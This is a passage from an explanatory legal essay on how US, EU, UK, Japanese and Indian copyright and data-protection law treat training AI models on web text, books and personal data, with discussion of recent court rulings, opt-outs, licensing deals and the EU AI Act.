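In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on AI developers that had trained on books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over Anthropic's use of their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Library Genesis and similar collections. Later it bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Judge William Alsup assessed each use separately. He ruled that training was fair use because the model learned from the books in order to write something different, and the authors did not allege that Claude had reproduced their work for users. Scanning was also fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper one. He ruled that keeping the pirated copies was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought the books and had planned to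 keep the copies permanently in a general library, even if it never trained on them.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Llama, a family of models that Meta trained on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but largely because of how the authors argued their case. They said Llama could repeat their books, but the evidence showed it would reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also claimed lost licence fees, which the judge thought was circular because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles her to charge one.

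Chhabria was more interested in market dilution, the idea that a model can flood the market with competing works even if it copies nobody's wording. The authors had offered almost no evidence of this. He thought many owners would win with better evidence, and he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write will lead to competing books. Chhabria answered that no schoolchild can produce countless competing works in almost no time. He is right about the difference in scale, but an individual owner would still have trouble proving her case. The law professor Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls individual rights "a poor fit" for this kind of speculative collective harm. A model trained without the engineer's guide could still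 give good advice about pumps, so she could hardly show that she lost readers because the developer copied it.

The two judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup regarded the pirated library as a separate use, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training. Lawyers are now having the same argument in the suits against OpenAI. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag would consider the source only when assessing the effect on the market, where he accepts that lawful access may be relevant.

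If unlawful access counts against fair use, a developer that got past a website's login or bot test would have a weaker fair use defense in an ordinary copyright suit, regardless of any circumvention claim.

### The search tool that competed with Westlaw

The most authoritative ruling so far comes from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. On 29 September 2026 it ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw.

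ROSS had first asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused, and ROSS instead bought training material from a company called LegalEase, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. Its writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The trial court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

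The appeals court agreed that this was not fair use. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to take Westlaw's customers. It advertised itself as an alternative, and some law firms switched. ROSS's users never saw the headnotes, but the judges treated training as only a step towards a rival product. They called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

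In April the same court had favored UpCodes, a website that republished, word for word, copyrighted standards that lawmakers had written into building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that UpCodes served the separate purpose of telling people what the law is, and that the standards' owner had not proved that the site took its market. A company may therefore be able to publish exact copies for a new purpose but infringe copyright by training on text that its users never see.

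The judges noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI. It only returned passages from existing opinions, whereas a chatbot writes new text for many purposes, most of them unrelated to any one source. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, nevertheless expects trouble for chatbot makers. That is plausible where a chatbot does the same job as its source, for instance by answering legal questions after training on a legal publisher's summaries. The ruling is harder to apply to a general model's use of a page about pumps. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, goes further, reading the ruling as barring fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That looks too broad, since the court's own summary of its decision relies on the similar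 purpose and direct competition.

Critics think ROSS should have won on a different ground. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote often has to follow a judge's words closely. Merger would also limit the engineer's rights in a sentence such as "close the valve before removing the pump".

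### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next ruling on chatbots may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who rejected Ziff Davis's robots.txt claim. He is handling about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those the Authors Guild and The New York Times brought in 2023. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. He had not yet ruled when Hendrix wrote five days later.

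These plaintiffs have evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their work, a kind of evidence the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked or did not use. The Times attached to its complaint many examples of ChatGPT repeating long stretches of its articles. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* reports that Stein has also let Ziff Davis pursue a claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could therefore be held liable for ChatGPT's output even if the court finds that training was lawful.

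In a brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that training was probably fair use but that retrieval, meaning fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). For a news publisher that is losing readers to chatbots, winning on retrieval might be more useful than winning on training.

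Lost licence fees could matter more in New York than they did in California. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the appeals court whose decisions bind Stein ruled against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission. Publishers can now point to dozens of AI deals, many of them with OpenAI, as evidence of a similar market. But the same court has held that owners cannot claim a market for transformative uses just by offering licences, and in 2015 it allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for a search tool. Much therefore depends on how transformative Stein thinks training is.

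Sag's brief adds that some licences buy access to data or protection from lawsuits, so they do not prove that anyone would pay for permission alone. That is true of some deals, but the argument is less persuasive when a developer already had an archive and later agreed to pay for it. Even then, the developer may only have wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

### The administration and Congress

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI. The department called training "exceedingly transformative" and market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). It argued that judges should assess a model's outputs separately from its training, and that copyright law does not recognise any harm to an existing article from a new one in the same genre.

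The department also warned that paid licensing would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage", according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026). It added that only the largest companies might be able to afford the fees, which would leave the market to a few of them. This is a reasonable concern about small developers, but it applies less to OpenAI, which could afford licences better than almost anyone. Stein is free to disregard the filing. The US Copyright Office took a different view from the department's in a pre-publication report in May 2025, which accepted market dilution as a harm that could count against a developer.

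Several senators want Congress to decide instead:

- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let people sue companies for training on their copyrighted works or personal data without express prior consent. Owners would not need to opt out, because silence would count as a refusal.
- Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, which he reintroduced the same month, would let an owner who suspects that a developer trained on her work obtain a subpoena for its records.
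- Adam Schiff and John Curtis proposed in February 2026 that developers notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data.

Congress has passed none of these bills, and any still pending will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. The TRAIN Act would probably help the engineer most in practice, even though it would give her no new right to refuse, because at present she can't find out whether a developer used her guide without suing first.

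### What infringement costs

An owner who wins can claim her actual losses. If she registered her work in time, she can instead choose statutory damages, which normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Rijo reports that the publishers suing OpenAI claim infringement of 10.8 million works. At $750 each, the damages would be $8.1 billion, although OpenAI could argue that many articles belong to collections that each count as one work.

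The prospect of such sums helps explain why Anthropic settled *Bartz* before the trial over its pirated library. It agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Most of the seven million pirated files did not qualify for payment. Many were duplicates, and many others were books without a timely US registration, a requirement few web pages would have met.

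Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them. It did not have to delete or retrain any model. The settlement covers only Anthropic's past conduct, so it gives the company no licence to train on the books in future. Authors can also still sue over what Claude writes.

No American court appears to have ordered a developer to delete or retrain a generative model for infringing copyright. The Copyright Act allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the Times has asked the court to include OpenAI's models in such an order. Judge Stein would first have to find that the training was unlawful, and probably that the models contain copies of the articles. Even then, he could decide that money was enough. Owners who want their work removed from a model, and not just payment for it, therefore have little basis for expecting a court to order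 its removal.

### Where the text comes from now

While the courts decide, developers have been buying licences. These are some of the better-known deals:

| Date | Owner | Developer | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press | OpenAI | Part of its news archive |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer | OpenAI | Articles for training and for answers in ChatGPT |
| May 2024 | News Corp | OpenAI | Current and archived articles, reportedly for over $250 million across five years |
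| November 2024 | HarperCollins | Microsoft, according to press reports | Older nonfiction books whose authors agree |
| May 2025 | The New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sports coverage, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year |
| January 2026 (announced) | Wikimedia Foundation | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others | Fast, reliable delivery of Wikipedia's text |

The HarperCollins deal let each author accept $2,500 for a three-year licence or refuse and have the book left out. Refusing could not stop another developer from buying a printed copy and scanning it, which Alsup accepted. Wikipedia's text is already free to reuse, so the Wikimedia deals illustrate Sag's point that companies often pay for access.

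Most people who write on the web will never receive an offer to license their work. Sag (2026) argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that licensing can work for large, valuable collections such as Reddit's, but not for the trillions of tokens that a leading model needs. The Copyright Alliance answers that robust licensing markets already exist. Both can be right, because the existing deals are mostly with owners who control a lot of text. A developer would spend more on finding and negotiating with an engineer who has written a few guides than those guides are worth to it. A collective like the one in Really Simple Licensing might lower that cost.

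Legal risk has changed the sources of training text more than its subjects. Anthropic, for example, moved from downloading pirated books to buying and scanning printed ones, so it could still train on history, medicine or chemistry. A developer that loses access to one newspaper can license another that covered the same events. But a developer may have no substitute for rare material if its owner refuses to sell and nobody else has a copy.

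The legal risk also gives developers a reason to disclose less about their data. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source of training data. Five months later, after authors had begun to sue, Meta said in its Llama 2 paper only that the data came from publicly available sources. Competition may also have motivated the change, which left authors less able to tell whether Meta had used their books.

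## What does an opt-out achieve in Europe and other jurisdictions?

In the European Union, a developer may copy most public web pages for AI training without asking, unless the rights holder has opted out in a valid form. An opt-out can therefore make copying an infringement in Germany or Hungary, even though it has no legal effect of its own in the United States. Judges still disagree about what makes an opt-out valid, and EU copyright law may not apply when a developer trains its model outside the EU.

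### Two permissions to mine

The rules come from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It defines text and data mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and correlations. Lawmakers adopted it more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and they were thinking of uses such as searching thousands of medical papers for links between genes and diseases. Whether the definition also covers training a chatbot has been disputed ever since.

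Mining usually requires copying, so the directive contains two exceptions to copyright:

- **Article 3** lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works that they can lawfully access, for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract cannot take the exception away.
- **Article 4** lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, and keep the copies as long as the mining requires. It does not apply if the rights holder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner. For material on the public web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example.

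An opt-out removes only the Article 4 exception. A university can still mine the page for research, and a company can still buy a licence. If a company trains on the page without a licence, the owner can sue for copyright infringement, and unlike an American owner, she does not need to have registered her work. But European courts often set damages at the licence fee the parties would have agreed on. For the engineer's guide to water pumps, that fee would be very small, so a court order to stop the copying might be worth more to her.

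### Which opt-outs count?

In the best-known case about the form of an opt-out, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit, for copying one of his pictures. LAION had built a free dataset of nearly six billion image links with captions, which Stability AI used to train its image generator. LAION's software downloaded the images to check that the captions matched them. It took Kneschke's picture from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated programs.

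The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It held that LAION was doing research, so the German version of Article 3 applied and an opt-out would have had no effect. Kneschke pointed to LAION's ties with Stability AI but did not prove that the company controlled LAION or got privileged access to its results. The judges added that they were inclined to accept terms in ordinary language as machine-readable. They saw a contradiction in letting companies build models that understand language without requiring their crawlers to process terms written in it.

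Kneschke lost again in December 2025, when Hamburg's higher court held that both exceptions protected LAION. The court applied a stricter test to the opt-out than the lower court had. Kneschke needed to show that software could reliably recognise and act on the agency's terms in 2021, when LAION made the copy, and he had not done so. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

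On this reasoning, a sentence that crawlers could not interpret in 2021 might be a valid opt-out in 2026, even if its wording has not changed. This makes sense technically, but it leaves the owner of an old website unsure when her opt-out became valid.

Even robots.txt can fail as an opt-out if its rules are too narrow. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court considered a claim by Dutch publishers against HowardsHome, which collected news for its clients. The publishers' robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot and a few other named AI crawlers, and the court did not accept this as a reservation of rights against HowardsHome. If other courts agree, the engineer's rule for GPTBot does not reserve any rights against a company whose crawler she has not named. The four companies' shared signal avoids this problem because it names a use instead of a crawler.

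The dispute about opt-outs written in ordinary language affects few websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled about 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains and estimated that at most 0.092% of sites in each country had an opt-out in their terms. Even among German sites, two thirds of which link to a terms page, counting those opt-outs would raise the total number of sites that opt out by only about 5%. However, one site can hold a great many works, as Kneschke's picture agency did.

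Lawenda also found that platforms and hosting companies had set 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones by default. The directive requires the rights holder to reserve the use "expressly", so a shopkeeper who has never seen the setting may not have reserved anything. A developer could argue this in court, but the reply would probably be that the shopkeeper let the platform manage her site and that a crawler cannot be expected to find out who set the opt-out. Forums are a harder case because the person who controls robots.txt does not own most of the posts.

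### When a model has memorised the text

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. It showed that ChatGPT would repeat the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on most of its claims.

The court held that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling and analysing its training data, but not lyrics that the finished model has memorised, because storing lyrics in a retrievable form is not analysis. It treated the memorised lyrics as copies even though they existed only as numbers spread across the model's parameters. It also held that ChatGPT's answers were further copies, and rejected OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible for them. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) explains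 that the operator is responsible because it controls the model's architecture and training data.

An owner whose text the model has memorised may therefore have a claim in Germany even if she never opted out. Few owners could bring such a claim. Song lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, which makes a model more likely to memorise them, but a model probably can't reproduce the engineer's guide if it appeared only once or twice in its training data. The ruling was also open to appeal, and other European judges need not share a trial court's view of the mining exception.

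### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, arose from a chatbot's summary of a news article. In July 2023, a Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. Someone later asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a summary. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini's response mentioned a pool 25 metres long and critics who feared for the animals, neither of which was in the article.

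The site's owner, Like Company, sued Google over Gemini's answers and its training. The company relied on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than claiming copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges independently, recommended that they reject the training questions as hypothetical. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives his two reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right does not cover training because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Some commentators had expected this. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI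 models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called training "the billion-euro question" but called its connection with the facts "spurious at best".

In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar still answers the training questions, though he warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. He thinks training involves copying protected works and that the mining exception generally allows this copying. He reaches the same answer after applying the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner.

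*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises two conditions. The developer must have lawful access, so it may not collect text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or bypass technical protections. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar names robots.txt as a common way to opt out, and Google-Extended as another. Like the Hamburg judges, he thinks website terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

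This gives robots.txt much more force than it has in New York, where Judge Stein compared the file to a sign on a lawn. Under Article 4, a readable refusal is enough to end a developer's permission to copy, so the file doesn't have to physically stop anyone, and Szpunar does not claim that it does.

A real barrier, such as a paywall, also protects an owner who forgot to opt out, because a developer that bypasses it has no lawful access and so cannot use the mining exception. Under American law, the equivalent claim depends on whether the barrier is an access control and who authorised it.

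Barriers also matter for retrieval, the part of the case that Szpunar wants the judges to decide. In his view, Google could infringe the publishers' right by getting past an effective barrier to fetch an article, or by giving an answer that reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot is free to repeat the facts. The dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe in either way, since the article was free to read and much of the summary was invented. This has the strange result that a chatbot is safer from this claim when it makes things up, because the right protects a publisher's wording and not its readers' understanding.

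Szpunar believes that his approach leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Thibault Schrepel, a competition scholar, disagrees. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion and found no source for 18 of them. He points out that Szpunar accepts that blocking Google's crawlers may affect a site's place in search results, while Google can use another publisher's article.

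Schrepel is right about AI answers in Google's search results, but his argument is weaker for the Gemini chatbot, which publishers can opt out of through Google-Extended. His point about substitutes still holds, because several newspapers usually report the same event, so none of them can charge much for its coverage.

The opinion does not bind the judges, although they often follow such opinions. They began deliberating in November and have not announced a date for the judgment. If they agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they may not answer them, and developers and publishers would have to wait for another case to learn whether the mining exception covers training.

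### What the AI Act adds

An owner can opt out correctly and still not know whether a developer has complied. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, tries to address this by placing two duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs, and they must publish a summary of their training content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the duties cover models released from 2 August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

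The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to show how companies can comply. Those that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- follow robots.txt when they crawl, along with other machine-readable opt-outs that standards bodies have adopted or rights holders widely use;
- not get past paywalls and other technical barriers;
- keep their crawlers away from websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
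- take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and give owners somewhere to complain.

The exclusion of piracy sites does not depend on an opt-out, which the operator of a pirate library would not make anyway. It relies on official lists, so a developer doesn't have to judge each site for itself. But pirate sites change addresses often, and a court may take months to recognise a new one. The promise also covers only crawling. If a developer downloaded the same books through a file-sharing network, the general rule on lawful access would apply instead.

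The Code has a larger gap for datasets that someone else has collected. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, the first draft would have required signatories to check whether their suppliers had respected opt-outs. The final version dropped that commitment. The AI Act's duties don't apply to Common Crawl because it does not provide a general-purpose model. A developer that trains on an old snapshot still needs a copyright policy, but the Code does not require the developer to do what the Apertus team did and check the snapshot against later refusals.

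Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still binds both companies. They can choose their own way to comply, but would have to persuade the Commission that it is good enough.

The training summary gives site owners limited information. On the Commission's form, developers list the names of large public datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large newspaper could well be on the list, but the engineer's small site almost certainly would not. A listed newspaper still cannot tell from the summary whether the developer copied its articles before or after it opted out.

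The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents that an individual owner cannot see, order a company to change its practices, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, lawmakers wrote in the AI Act's introduction that the Commission should not check training data work by work. Owners receive nothing from a fine, so they would still have to sue for copyright infringement to be paid.

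### A list of protocols and perhaps a register

Much of the uncertainty about which opt-outs are valid would disappear if the Commission named the formats that developers must read. It began consulting on a list of formats in December 2025. The technology industry is wary of a long list. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, warned in September that the Commission might make AI development harder and more expensive by mandating opt-out mechanisms that don't work, and urged it to support international standards instead. He was writing for a website run by a trade association whose members include Google and Meta.

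He has a point about cost, since developers would have to build and test software for every format on the list. But waiting for an international standard also harms owners, as the slow progress of the IETF's drafts has shown. In the meantime, developers decide which opt-outs they will recognise, and an owner who picks an unpopular format may find out only in court that it didn't count. Lawenda found that TDMRep, a format designed specifically for the directive, was the main mechanism for less than 2% of opt-outs in each of the five countries he studied.

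The Commission has also ordered a study of whether a central register of opt-outs is feasible. A register could list works instead of web addresses. If it stored a digital fingerprint of the engineer's guide, a developer could recognise the guide on a forum or in an old Common Crawl snapshot and leave it out. Current website signals cannot do that. But someone would have to check who owns each work, and a photographer with 50,000 pictures might have to register every one. A fingerprint would also miss a reworded copy of the guide.

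### Britain, Japan and India

Other countries have made quite different choices about commercial training:

| Place | May a company train without permission? | What does a refusal do? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Generally yes, on lawfully accessible works | Removes the permission, if the form is valid |
| United States | Only if training is fair use | Nothing by itself |
| United Kingdom | Generally no | Owners do not need one |
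| Japan | Generally yes | Usually little, but a barrier may count |
| India (proposal) | Yes, if it pays | Nothing |

British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. This is one of the strictest rules anywhere, but it may achieve little if a rights holder cannot show that the training took place in Britain. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

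Getty then argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store any of the photographs. The judge found only limited trademark infringement, in some images where the model had reproduced Getty's watermarks. The judge later let Getty appeal on the copyright question.

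The Munich court decided a week later that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the evidence was different. GEMA had nine lyrics that the model could reproduce, while Getty's argument was about a model that had learned from its photographs without storing them. A British judge might rule differently on a model that reproduced a whole song.

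The British government proposed a European-style exception with an opt-out in December 2024. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it, and only 3% of those who answered the consultation's main questionnaire supported it. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, so commercial training in Britain still generally needs a licence.

Japan's copyright exception for AI training covers commercial use and has no formal opt-out. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has let people use works for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in them, and it lists data analysis as an example. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, or if the developer also wants the model to reproduce the expression in particular works.

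Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave refusals some indirect weight in its 2024 guidance. If a publisher uses robots.txt to keep out AI crawlers and appears to be planning to sell its articles as a dataset, a developer that bypasses the block and copies them might be causing unreasonable harm. A refusal may therefore help owners who have something to sell, but not those who simply object. The guidance does not bind courts.

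India is considering a compulsory licence. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for a royalty based on their revenue. A central body would collect and distribute the money. Owners could not refuse, even if they objected to AI on principle. The engineer would be paid something without hiring a lawyer, though probably not much, and the central body would have to decide how much one guide among billions of pages is worth.

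*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), which Meta funded, defends the European approach as a compromise but argues that every such rule is a trade-off, because easier access for developers means less money for owners. It also points out that copyright still applies to a model's output, even in countries with generous training rules. That helps some owners more than others, since a songwriter can object when a chatbot repeats her lyrics, but an engineer can't object when it explains her method in its own words.

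### Can a developer simply train abroad?

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its borders. A developer could therefore try to train a model in the country with the most permissive rule and then sell it in Europe. Getty's experience suggests this can work.

Recital 106 of the AI Act provides that companies selling general-purpose models in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever they train, so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, doubts that this works. In the Wolters Kluwer post on extraterritoriality, he argues that a recital explains a law but cannot create a duty that is missing from its articles. He also argues that the copying Article 4 regulates happens before and during training, so if all of it took place in the United States, selling the model in Europe later does not infringe European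 copyright.

In his view, a company that ignored opt-outs while training abroad would at worst break the AI Act, and he finds even that result odd when the company has obeyed the copyright law that applied to it. Eleonora Rosati, by contrast, argues that EU law can reach copying abroad when it is essential to a model that people use in the EU. Quintais replies that EU law treats training a model and making it available as separate acts. His reading fits copyright's territorial tradition better, although it would give lawmakers much less than they wanted from the AI Act.

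A developer that trains its model abroad may still do some of the copying in the EU. Quintais accepts that EU law should apply if a developer's scraping has a clear connection with EU territory. Alexander Peukert proposes looking at whether the websites' servers are in the EU. This test works for a small site on a single machine in Munich, but a network such as Cloudflare may deliver a German newspaper's article to an American crawler from a computer in Virginia.

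Szpunar discusses training outside the EU only in the part of his opinion on hypothetical matters. He is more definite about retrieval, concluding that the EU may apply the press publishers' right without exceeding its territorial limits. GEMA's victory suggests another way to challenge models trained outside the EU. If a model contains a copy of a song, the songwriter can object to that copy or to the lyrics that German users receive, without proving where the developer trained the model.

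The EU may also close this gap by changing the law. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* reports that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee wants EU copyright law to cover every general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its developer trained it. The committee also called for itemised lists of the copyrighted works used in training. The committee's report is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the legislation.

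For large developers, commercial reasons may matter more than the legal argument. A company that has signed the Code has promised to follow robots.txt both inside and outside the EU. Running one crawler that obeys opt-outs everywhere is also much cheaper than training a separate model for Europe. A developer with no European customers has neither reason to comply, and if it trains in Japan, it can ignore most European opt-outs without breaking any law that applies to it.

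## Which laws already keep particular content out of training data?

Some laws restrict data because of what it contains, even when the owner has licensed it, whereas copyright and contract law depend on ownership and agreement. European data protection law restricts the use of information about people, criminal law in most countries forbids possessing images of child sexual abuse, and China requires developers to keep prohibited content, including political speech, out of their training data. These laws are the closest existing precedents for a rule against training on hazardous content.

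### Personal data on public pages

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, even if that person published it. Suppose a member of the engineer's forum writes, under his own name, that arthritis makes it hard for him to turn a valve. A developer would need a legal basis under the GDPR to train on that post, even if the engineer and the member had both licensed the copyright in it.

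Asking everyone for consent is impractical, because a scraper usually has no contact with the people it collects data about. Most developers rely instead on what the GDPR calls legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how this applies to scraping in a draft from July 2026, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A developer has to pass all three parts of a test:

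1. It has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose and could not do as well with less of it, or with synthetic data.
3. The interests of the people concerned do not override its own. This depends on how private the data is, what people could reasonably expect, and what the developer does to protect them.

Under the draft, robots.txt affects the third part. If a platform uses robots.txt and bot tests to prohibit scraping, and tells its users that nobody may train AI on their data, those users cannot reasonably expect a developer to train on it. The engineer could therefore strengthen her members' position by refusing crawlers. Not having a robots.txt file does not count as her members' consent.

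The EDPB also wants developers to skip sites that clearly oppose scraping and sites used mainly by children. It wants them to filter out data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, much as the Apertus team did, but that kind of filter would miss the sentence about arthritis, which has no such format.

That sentence is also health data, one of the "special categories" that nobody may process unless a specific exception applies. A crawler can't tell in advance which pages contain such data. The EDPB suggests drawing on a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court let search engines deal with sensitive data when someone complains, rather than check every page beforehand. A developer that collected health data by accident might similarly comply if it had tried to filter it out, deleted whatever it later found, and kept the model from revealing the rest.

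### Clearview AI and Meta

The strictest decisions on scraping concern Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from public websites. It converted each face into measurements and sold police a tool for finding other pictures of the same person. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total and ordered it to stop or to delete data. They did not accept that its commercial interest justified the collection, because people who post holiday photos do not expect to appear in a police search tool, and because facial measurements used for identification are a special category of personal data under the GDPR.

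Clearview argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. In 2023 France fined it €5.2 million for failing to show that it had obeyed an earlier order. Regulators have had little success collecting its fines. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, so regulators no longer have to weigh anyone's interests in such cases.

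In May 2025, the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Meta had announced that the training would start on 27 May, four days after the ruling. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. They reasoned that the posts were already public and that users could keep theirs out of the training data, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*.

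According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges considered that people who mention their own health in a public post have "manifestly made public" that information, which exempts it from the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. If a post reveals sensitive information about someone else, they thought the ban applies only once that person asks for its removal. They were unsure about this last point and said they would refer it to the EU's highest court if the case went to a full trial. They also accepted that Meta reduced the risk by removing names and contact details, even though it left faces in photographs recognisable.

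The ruling is preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. It also helps web scrapers less than it helps Meta, which could tell its own users about the plan and give them a way to object. The forum member with arthritis may never learn that a crawler visited, so his right to object is of little use to him.

### Personal data in a finished model

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers what happens when a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully. The model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, whether by a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant. If the developer can show this, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. Otherwise, regulators decide case by case how to respond, and in a serious case could order the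 developer to erase the model.

The EDPB accepts in its scraping guidelines that nobody can yet easily delete a person's data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's critique, argues that this undermines the comparison with search engines. A search engine can remove a result for one person, who can then check that it has gone, but an AI developer can only filter the model's answers. In practice, the developer therefore complies by keeping good records of its efforts.

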